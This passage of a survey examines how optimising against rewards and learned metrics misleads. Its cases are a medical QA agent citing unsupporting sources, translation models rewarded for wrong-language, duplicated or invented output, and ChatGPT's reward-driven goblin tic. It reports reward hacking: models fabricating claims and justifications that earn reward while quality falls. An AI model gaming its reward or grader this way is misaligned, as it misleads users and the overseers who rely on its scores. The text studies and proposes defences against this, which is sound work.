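A model can also give the right answer while citing a document that does not support it. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) examines this in a medical question-answering system. The 7-billion-parameter model searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge base and research abstracts, then writes a summary of the evidence with citations and a final answer.

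After SFT, the researchers trained one version with a reward for correct final answers. Because this reward did not involve preferences between answers, the experiment is not evidence about preference optimisation itself, but it shows that an average score can hide the fact that answers have become less well supported by the image or document.

The training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%. But on 800 questions, the share of claims with no citation, or with a cited source that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The composite quality score, an average of five grades from GPT-5.5, still went up.

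| Component, graded from 0 to 5 | After SFT | After correctness training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | +0.60 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | +0.30 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | −0.43 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | +0.78 |
| Avoidance of overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | −0.10 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | +0.23 |

In one example, the model recommended the right drugs for a patient with diabetes and heart disease. But it also wrote that one of them had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial it had not retrieved. The true figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The answer still received the full reward.

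The full version of MedAgent-R1 gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the summary passes an automatic check against its citation. Accuracy was 75.1%, and the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%. Removing only this condition, while still rewarding supported claims separately, raised the share to 12.8%. GPT-5.5 assessed the claims for these figures, and a different model did the checking during training, which reduces the risk of metric interference. Two physicians also found far more unsupported claims in summaries from the version trained on correctness alone.

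### Following instructions and keeping to the facts

How often a model makes unsupported claims can also change independently of how well it follows instructions. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to read a post and a written policy and decide whether the post broke the rules. This reward, too, depended on whether the final label was correct. They tracked failures to follow instructions separately from claims that the policy or the evidence did not support.

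Liu and colleagues found that applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model made the model worse at following instructions and led to off-topic or badly structured reasoning. Starting with supervised fine-tuning prevented this, but unsupported claims then became more frequent. The reasoning kept its format while the model increasingly wrote plausible justifications for the label that would earn the reward. The paper shows these changes as curves based on automatic judges' assessments, so their direction is clearer than their size.

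A fall in detected errors could also be misleading. When only correct labels were rewarded, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 19% for an answer with two claims. The share of answers with an error would drop sharply even though each claim was as unreliable as before.

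### Swapping the source

Checking claims against a source shows whether the source supports them, but not whether the model used it. A researcher can test this by keeping the question and replacing the source. Chen and colleagues tested each version of their model with evidence retrieved for a different question, and then with a message that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Accuracy with the right evidence | With another question's evidence | With no evidence |
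|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Correctness reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Full MedAgent-R1 | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

With the right evidence, the full model and the version trained only on correctness differ by half a percentage point in accuracy. With irrelevant evidence, the full model loses 17 points and the correctness-only version loses 5. The correctness-only version must have answered most of the questions from memory, since it did almost as well with irrelevant sources. Average accuracy could not show this, because the right source and the model's memory usually lead to the same answer.

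The exact losses are less certain than the difference between them. Chen and colleagues say the test used 800 questions, but the accuracies in the first column are identical to their averages over the full benchmarks, which contain several thousand questions. Some of each loss may therefore reflect a different mix of questions. This would affect all three versions similarly, so it could hardly explain the 11-point gap between the losses.

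When the search fails, the version trained on correctness gives more right answers than the full model. The full model may then be giving wrong answers, or it may be saying that the evidence is insufficient, as instructed. The accuracy figures do not separate the two, so a large loss of accuracy is not a good result in itself.

An unrelated source is easy to recognise as unrelated. In the *mDPO* experiments, training with random images as the rejected ones worked less well than using crops of the original image. A more demanding test would change a single detail in the source, such as the colour of a car in a picture or a date in an article to be summarised. If the output still gives the original colour or date, the model did not take that detail from the changed source.

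## Machine translation trained and graded by the same metrics

A translation should contain everything in its source and nothing else, so omissions and inventions ought to be easier to detect than in a summary or an image description. But most developers can't afford bilingual raters for dozens of languages, so they rely on learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX. They use these metrics to select training data, build preference pairs, provide rewards in reinforcement learning and pick the best of several outputs. They often grade the finished system with the same metrics or closely related ones, so a flaw that the metrics share can go unnoticed at every stage.

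### How a learned metric scores a translation

BLEU and chrF are older overlap metrics like ROUGE. BLEU compares a translation's words with those of a human reference translation, and chrF compares the characters, so both can undervalue a good paraphrase. If the reference is "The meeting was called off", the translation "The meeting was cancelled" loses points even though it means the same thing.

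COMET, a learned metric, uses the source, the translation and a reference, so it can treat "cancelled" and "called off" as equivalent. Quality estimation metrics, such as COMETKiwi, use only the source and the translation. MetricX and xCOMET are hybrids that work with or without a reference. Higher scores are better on the COMET metrics, whereas MetricX estimates the severity of errors from 0 (none) to 25. Developers who use MetricX as a reward reverse the sign, so the best reward is 0 and the worst is −25.

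Preference training relies heavily on quality estimation because most new source sentences have no reference translation. Scoring is harder without a reference because the metric can only detect omissions by comparing the translation with the source, and its input does not specify the target language.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give metric interference a formal definition. Normally a metric M assigns the score M(x, h(x), r) to a system's translation h(x) of a source x, given a reference r. Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′:

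$$\text{score} = M\big(x,\; h(x;\, M'),\; r\big)$$

Metric interference occurs when a translation system is built and graded with the same metric, or with two metrics that make similar errors. Interference is direct when a metric picks the final translation from several candidates, and indirect when it influences the model through training data or a reward, as in preference optimisation. Pombal and colleagues expect indirect interference to distort scores less, but they did not test preference optimisation. They cite a 2024 study that found scores were overestimated after preference optimisation.

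In their data-filtering experiment on indirect interference, they trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 translated sentences chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by one of three quality estimation metrics. These are the results for English to Chinese.

| Training data selected by | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.70 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
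| COMETKiwi | 26.16 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 24.16 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each learned metric gave its best score to the model trained on data that metric had selected, so these scores cannot show which filter is best. But every filtered model beat the one trained on randomly selected data on all four metrics, so filtering probably did improve the translations.

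### Choosing among candidates with the grading metric

Direct interference had a larger effect. Pombal and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter translation model, Tower-v2, write 20 candidates for each source sentence. They chose among them by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which treats the other candidates as stand-ins for a reference:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x,\, y,\, y_j)$$

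This method picks the candidate with the highest average score against the rest. The table compares it with greedy decoding (temperature zero), again for English to Chinese.

| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |
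| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET, a learned metric, raised the COMET score by more than a point but lowered chrF and BLEU by about four points. Two language-model judges produced a similar pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. Choosing candidates with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the average grade it gave from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

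The fall in word overlap may reflect freer wording chosen by MBR with a learned metric, rather than worse translations. Pombal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred the output of this method to greedy translations. But the COMET gain no longer has its usual meaning. Between ordinary systems, a lead of more than one COMET point would imply that people prefer the leading system over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high for a system that used COMET to choose its output.

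Sentence-level comparisons support this. When the researchers compared greedy translations by a large and a small version of Tower-v2, COMET and chrF agreed on which was better for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared MBR with greedy decoding, agreement fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF did not. Based on their fitted line, a sentence with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average.

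### Human ratings and related metrics

Human ratings from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition, showed the same distortion. A version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. Pombal and colleagues plotted COMET differences against differences in human scores for English to Chinese, and the gap was again shifted in favour of the system that had used COMET. The inflation varied from sentence to sentence, so the plot does not give a single figure for it.

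A common precaution is to tune with one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the two metrics make different errors. BLEURT and COMET have a correlation of 0.75 on individual sentences, and Pombal and colleagues point out that learned metrics often share training data and architectures. When they used BLEURT for MBR, COMET scores shifted relative to chrF much as they did when they used COMET itself, but less strongly. In every language pair except English to Chinese, MBR with one learned metric improved the scores on all the learned metrics. Some of this agreement may come from shared errors, so it may not be independent confirmation that the translations improved.

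Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, tries to estimate the COMET score a translation would have received without interference. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict COMET from chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, using greedy translations that no metric had selected. They then replaced the MBR system's COMET scores with the model's predictions.

The correction was tested by comparing how metrics and people ranked the MBR system against other WMT24 systems. Soft pairwise accuracy is at its maximum when a metric ranks two systems in the same order as people do and with the same statistical confidence.

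| Metric | Accuracy, all systems | Accuracy, high-quality systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, used for MBR | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Across all systems, MintAdjust outperformed COMET by 0.0001. COMETKiwi and MetricX did slightly worse than the metric that had chosen the translations, so switching to either would not have helped.

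The best version of MintAdjust used only reference-based metrics, learned from all the other systems' translations, and reached 0.866. A plain average of rescaled sentence scores from the same metrics reached 0.846, which means much of the improvement came from choosing better metrics. The researchers also identified the best combination from its results on the test set, and all these comparisons involve only one system with interference. The evidence that the distortion exists is much stronger than the evidence that MintAdjust corrects it.

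### Rewarding translations into the wrong language

Reinforcement learning against a quality metric can produce much worse failures. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (March 2026) trained models to translate among 101 languages, many with few existing translations, using MetricX scores computed without reference translations. They found that MetricX gave high scores to several kinds of bad output.

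Their main example is an English sentence about making gymnastics safe for athletes, which the model should have translated into Chinese.

| Output | MetricX reward (0 is best, −25 worst) |
|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| The same Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |

The invented clause says that athletes can concentrate on training without worrying about safety. The Korean translation containing it scored 97.90 out of 100 on xCOMET, the best of the four outputs.

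The repeated translation exploits the hybrid design of MetricX, which receives its inputs as one string in which a reference may follow the translation. Liu and colleagues think the second copy took the place of the reference, so the metric compared the translation with itself. A model with half a billion parameters repeated its translation in every output of a preliminary experiment, although the larger models did not.

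The main experiments started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual translation model. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. The KL penalty did not prevent this, at least at the weight used (β = 0.01).

### A reward with two extra checks

To remove these loopholes, Liu and colleagues added a language check and a measure of word alignment. A translation in the wrong language now received −25 regardless of its quality. Otherwise its reward was

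$$r(x,y) = \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of words in the translation that match something in the source, and R is the share of source words that match something in the translation. A separate language model finds the matches.

Suppose a source has 20 words and a faithful translation also has 20, with 18 matches. P and R are both 0.9, so alignment adds 18 points to the reward. If the model appends ten invented words, P falls to 0.6 and the alignment bonus falls to 14.4, a loss of 3.6 points. A better MetricX score could not offset that loss if the faithful version already scored better than −3.6. An omission lowers R in the same way.

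The next table shows averages over 1,414 language pairs, each counted in one direction. spBLEU is a version of BLEU designed for many languages. The human references contained 62 tokens on average.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
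| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

The xCOMET average in the second row is near zero because the researchers replaced the metric's score with the minimum whenever a translation was in the wrong language. Even with this correction, the model in the third row has the highest xCOMET score in the table, although its translations are too long and its spBLEU score is below the starting model's. Choosing between the last two models by xCOMET would have selected the one that padded its translations.

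MetricX was misleading in the same way. When the researchers varied the weight on word alignment, the MetricX score was best at a weight of zero, where the spBLEU score was worst. They chose a weight of 20 because it gave the best spBLEU score.

Other evaluations also favoured the full method. The average grade from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model used as a judge, rose from 57.3 to 67.0. In blind comparisons of translations from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the full method's output in 42% of cases and the starting model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, the shares were 51% and 10%. The human comparisons cover only two of the 1,414 directions, but they are stronger evidence of improvement than the gain in MetricX, which was part of the reward.

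The language figures are also partly circular, because the reward and the evaluation used the same language detector, GlotLID. A model could have learned to produce text that GlotLID misidentifies. Neither the spBLEU scores nor the human comparisons suggest that this happened often, but evaluating with a second detector would have tested it directly.

### A reward model that cannot keep up

A reward model can also become unreliable simply because the translator changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *RIVAL* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Chat to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the smaller Qwen model's with 99.5% accuracy.

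The researchers then used this reward model, without further updates, to train the translator. The reward kept rising, and the length of the translations looked normal. But the gap between the model's translations and GPT-4o's own, as graded by GPT-4o, first narrowed and then widened. The translator had begun to earn high rewards for invented content that was not in the subtitles.

The reward model reached 99.5% accuracy on an easy task. The two translators had consistently different styles, so it could identify GPT-4o's work without checking whether each sentence matched the source. Its training data included the translator's early mistakes but none of the invented content that appeared later.

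*RIVAL* trains the reward model and the translator in turn. After each round, the reward model learns to separate GPT-4o's translations from the translator's latest ones, with some older translations mixed in. The translator then trains against the updated reward. The first round in the table used a reward model trained only on the starting model's translations.

| Model | GPT-4o grade | COMETKiwi |
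|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| *RIVAL*, round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| *RIVAL*, round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| *RIVAL*, round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Updating the reward model helped in the second round, but in the third the GPT-4o grade fell while COMETKiwi continued to rise. The training target was GPT-4o's translations, so GPT-4o is not an independent grader, and a translator could earn better grades partly by adopting its style.

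The two kinds of metric also diverged on WMT news data. Over three rounds of English to Chinese, COMETKiwi rose from 69.64 to 71.91 while BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14. Li and colleagues interpret this as freer translation that preserves the meaning. That is possible, but MBR with COMET produced the same pattern of scores, and there are no human ratings of these translations to test this interpretation.

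They also trained the reward model to predict BLEU and added this prediction to the reward. BLEU rose to 39.39 and COMETKiwi to 72.60 by the third round. Training was more stable, but BLEU was now part of the target and so no longer an independent check.

### Partial omissions

When a fluent translation leaves out half a clause, the error is harder to notice than the worst failures described so far, which are obvious to anyone who reads the output. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well metrics detect such errors on HalOmi, a set of translations in which people marked hallucinations and omissions. They measured the correlation between each metric and the human labels, first without the partial errors and then with them.

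| Metric | Omissions: partial errors left out | Omissions: all | Hallucinations: partial errors left out | Hallucinations: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi-XXL | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| xCOMET | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Word alignment | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Coverage score | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For the coverage score, Gemini 2.0 Flash estimates how much of the source's meaning the translation preserves. Every metric's correlation fell when the test included partial omissions. Some drop is expected, because a test with only clear successes and clear failures is easier for any metric. But the two quality estimation metrics lost 0.11 to 0.12, while the coverage score lost 0.08 from a higher starting level.

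On average, the quality metrics correctly scored partial omissions between complete translations and full omissions. xCOMET's mean score was 79.5 for complete translations, 52.9 for partial omissions and 16.1 for full omissions. But the metrics are less reliable on individual sentences, which make up preference pairs.

In one example, a translation into Chinese left the English word "evacuated" in the middle of the sentence. COMETKiwi-XXL scored this translation 80.08 and a complete translation by GPT-4o-mini 73.88. A preference pair built from these scores would train the model to prefer the incomplete translation.

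### Contrastive preference optimisation

Many translation researchers train on such pairs with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant of DPO that has no reference model. For a preferred translation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)}\right) \;-\; \log\pi(y^+\mid x)$$

The first term rewards a larger margin, and the second is the SFT term that other researchers add to DPO against likelihood displacement.

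Wang and colleagues kept CPO but corrected the scores used to choose its preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini sort each translation into one of four faithfulness classes, then multiplied the translation's COMETKiwi-XXL score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the class. The translation containing "evacuated" fell into the third class, so its score dropped from 80.08 to 24.0, well below the complete translation's 73.88. Their method, M²PO, also trains on several pairs per sentence, so that it uses moderately flawed translations as well as the best and worst.

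After ordinary CPO, 6.1% of a 9-billion-parameter model's translations had a coverage score in the middle range, where partial errors are common. M²PO reduced this to 3.0%. Different language models classified the training data and graded the results, which reduces interference between the two steps. But the models performed nearly the same task, so they may overlook the same omissions.

Human raters also checked 450 translations, with extra weight on difficult cases. They judged 72.7% of the starting model's translations fully faithful, compared with 89.1% after M²PO. They did not rate a model trained with ordinary CPO, so their ratings confirm the overall improvement but don't show how much the corrected scores contributed.

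### Preference pairs chosen to reduce hallucination

Preference training can also target rare, severe hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) started from ALMA-7B-R, a translation model already trained with CPO. They used it to translate millions of English news sentences into five languages, then compared the meaning of each translation with its source using a detector called BLASER 2.0-QE.

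If a translation's BLASER similarity score was 2.5 or less out of 5, it counted as a hallucination and became the rejected half of a pair. For the preferred half, the model generated 40 new translations of the same sentence, and the researchers used another similarity model, LaBSE, to select the closest match. They kept the pair only if the new translation passed the BLASER check. This produced about 16,600 pairs without human labelling.

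Training on these pairs lowered the average hallucination rate from 0.127% to 0.005% on unseen sentences, a 96% reduction. The average score on COMET metrics in general translation tests fell from 81.8 to 80.8. When the researchers mixed in ALMA's original preference data, the score recovered to 81.6 and the hallucination rate stayed at 0.005%. The rate also fell by 89% for French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data.

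Both parts of the CPO loss were necessary. The table shows the number of hallucinations in almost half a million development sentences per language.

| Target language | Before training | Margin term only | SFT term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

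The margin term alone worked well in four languages but made the model hallucinate in roughly 18% of its Russian translations. An average over all five languages would have hidden both the Russian failure and the success in the other four. The failure fits the known risk of likelihood displacement, although Tang and colleagues did not trace the cause. The SFT term alone increased hallucinations in three languages.

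### A detector that also graded the result

BLASER was used both to build the training pairs and to measure the hallucination rate afterwards. The model may therefore have learned to avoid what BLASER detects rather than hallucination in general, and the 96% figure does not show which.

Changing the detector's threshold provides a partial test. Hallucinations fell by 96% at the threshold used to build the pairs, by 87% when Tang and colleagues also counted somewhat milder mismatches, and by 75% under a still broader definition. The improvement extends beyond the training threshold but weakens. Some of the weakening is harmless, since a broader definition includes more translations that are not really hallucinations.

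Other evidence suggests that much of the reduction is real. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones that the detector had flagged in the development data. They did not search the unflagged translations, so this check doesn't measure how many hallucinations BLASER misses. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of the flagged translations were repetitive loops, which can be detected without BLASER by counting repeated phrases. The researchers report that such a count also confirmed the reduction. The evidence for a reduction in fluent inventions still depends mostly on BLASER.

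The recovery in general quality has a similar weakness, because the preference scores in ALMA's original data are averages of COMETKiwi-XXL and xCOMET, two of the three metrics used to measure general quality. The rise from 80.8 to 81.6 after adding that data may therefore overstate the gain a reader would notice.

### Evaluations that still work after optimisation

Blind human ratings are the safest way to decide which of two optimised systems translates better, if the raters read both languages and did not supply the training labels. But they often miss very rare failures. At a hallucination rate of 0.005%, a random sample of 1,000 translations has only a 5% chance of containing one. To measure such low rates, developers need to run a detector over a much larger set and have people check both the translations it flags and a sample of the rest.

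BLEU and chrF are useful as warning signs because they don't share the learned metrics' training data. A fall in either score while COMET rises is a good reason to read the translations. But the two scores are a poor basis for ranking translations, as chrF's accuracy of 0.596 in the WMT24 comparison shows. BLEU also stops being an independent check once it becomes part of the reward.

Detecting specific faults requires tests designed for them. A language detector can find translations in the wrong language, and word alignment or a coverage score can find missing and invented content, provided that developers did not also use these tools to build the training data or the reward.

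Developers can also test a metric before they train against it. They can delete a clause from some good translations, add an invented clause to others, and check how often the metric scores the damaged version below the original. A metric that often fails this test will reward the same omissions and inventions during training.

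## Goblins in ChatGPT and the narrowing of vocabulary

A careful reader can find a missing clause or an answer in the wrong language by reading a single translation, but other effects of training appear only when someone compares thousands of answers. From late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often, usually in metaphors, and OpenAI took months to work out why.

### A rise in creature words

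OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of goblins in ChatGPT to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

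The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Among the phrases that users reported, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), was "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI found that the creatures clustered in answers to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio of mentions per response between Nerdy and everything else is therefore

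$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

A general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. But the figure of 78 does not measure the effect of training, because Nerdy also had its own system prompt, a set of instructions placed before a conversation. The instructions were to use playful language and to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. A model with those instructions would probably mention goblins more often even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. The evidence for training was the growth in mentions from one release to the next.

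### The reward for being nerdy

The investigators compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The model had written all of these answers during reinforcement learning, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with the comparison. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the answers containing either word higher.

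OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. The chance of a fluke is higher than that because this reward was picked as the most suspicious of several, but it belonged to the personality that already produced most of the goblin mentions, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

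The size of the advantage is also unreported, but it need not have been large. In RLHF at β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 points would multiply an answer's odds by about 2.7, roughly the increase after GPT-5.1. OpenAI has not said what objective it used, so this only illustrates how small an advantage can be enough.

Comparing answers to the same task removes differences in subject, but an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. The reward might have favoured the general tone rather than the word itself. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again would separate the two explanations, but the published account describes no such test.

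### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the mentions came from answers outside the Nerdy personality, where this reward did not apply. To see whether the pattern was spreading beyond that personality, OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

Suppose goblins appear in 100 of every 10,000 answers with the prompt and in 1 of every 10,000 without it. If training triples both rates, they become 300 and 3, so the absolute increases are very different even though the proportional increase is the same. This would happen if training raised the logit of "goblin" by about the same amount in every context. A shared shift of this kind caused the much more severe collapse onto "textt". It is unknown whether anything similar happened in ChatGPT, because the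 account contains no measurements of the model's internals.

OpenAI tentatively concludes that the wider habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel increase fits that conclusion, but another reward active in the same run could have raised both rates. A cleaner experiment would repeat the run without the Nerdy reward and check whether mentions of goblins still increased.

### Reused answers and GPT-5.5

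OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy. Transfer within one training run does not explain why the habit continued without the personality.

OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, some of its answers go into the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the next round of training makes the tic even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words.

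Such a loop can compound. If a word starts in 1 answer in 10,000 and each of three generations multiplies its rate by 2.75, it ends up in about 21 in 10,000. The KL penalty would do little to stop this if the reference model is the new SFT model, as is usual. That model has already learned to overuse the word from the reused answers, so staying close to it preserves the overuse.

A similar habit appeared in an open model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern, involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

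OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI used the system prompt in Codex to instruct that model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that the instruction appeared twice. It suppressed the words without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

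### Why a word count caught it

Most evaluations grade one answer at a time, and a grader who sees a single coding answer that calls a bug a little goblin has no reason to object if the answer fixes the bug. OpenAI says the habit developed gradually, without the drop in a test score or jump in a training metric that usually reveals a problem with a model. The Nerdy reward did not flag the habit either, and tended to be higher when the creatures appeared.

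Ordinary test sets are also too small to detect such a change. If a word's rate rises from 1 to 2.75 in 10,000 answers, a test with 1,000 answers has only a 24% chance of containing the word at all after the rise. A million answers from real use would contain about 100 mentions before the rise and 275 after, a difference too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI checked "goblin" because one researcher happened to notice it. A more systematic method, which doesn't require knowing which word to look for, is to count every word in the output of two versions of a model and list the ones whose frequency has changed most.

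### What outsiders can check

The evidence about the goblins comes almost entirely from the company whose model had the problem. The company's account does not include the text of the Nerdy reward, its weight among the other rewards, the training settings or the raw counts. Without those counts, goblins could still have been rare after a rise of 175%. The account also gives no figures for a model trained from the start with the corrected rewards and data, so it cannot show that the fix lasted.

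It is also unclear how closely the case fits preference optimisation in the narrow sense. Mother Jones attributes the reward to human evaluators ranking the playful answers higher, but OpenAI says only that the reward was designed to encourage the personality. The reward may have come from human comparisons, from a language model following written criteria, or from something else.

A small independent test, published on the forum LessWrong as *goblin mode 24 hours later*, failed to reproduce the habit. Its author asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never answered "goblin" when asked for a creature beginning with G or for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.2 gave that answer five times to the first question and eight times to the second. The author took the results as evidence against an effect of RLHF and suspected that coding personas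 caused the mentions of goblins.

The test is too small for that conclusion. Even if none of ten answers mentions a goblin, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A question about animals is also a poor way to find a word that appears mainly in metaphors about ovens and software. The post also cites evidence of the habit in traffic on LM Arena, a site where users compare models. That traffic would be a better independent check because it involves ordinary requests.

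### Overused words in scientific abstracts

Researchers can examine a similar change more closely in models whose developers release versions from before and after preference training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B Base and its Instruct version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each model continue them. They compared word frequencies in the two sets of continuations, each more than two million words long.

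| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The use of "nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but that figure is imprecise because the baseline of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the whole set. The entry for "radar" is an accident of the sample, because several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model kept to the subject. Still, the Instruct model also used 813 of the 814 words on the full list significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

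The two models differ in instruction tuning and safety training as well as preference training, since Instruct had been through all three. Juzek and Ward set the first two aside because neither is known to cause word overuse. That assumption looks weaker given the goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data.

They therefore tested human raters directly. For each of 50 papers, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of an abstract from the same keywords. The researchers discarded versions containing notorious words such as "delve" and "realm", then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more of the words on their list. They recruited 400 raters from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire people for this work, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants.

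Raters chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences among raters and among pairs, but its published significance test compares the preference with 0% instead of 50%. The analysis implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is weak evidence of a preference (p of about 0.13).

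A preference of that size, if real, could matter after optimisation. In the Bradley–Terry model, winning 52.4% of comparisons corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.096, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6. That alone could not explain why "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, particularly since the advantage applies to a whole group of words.

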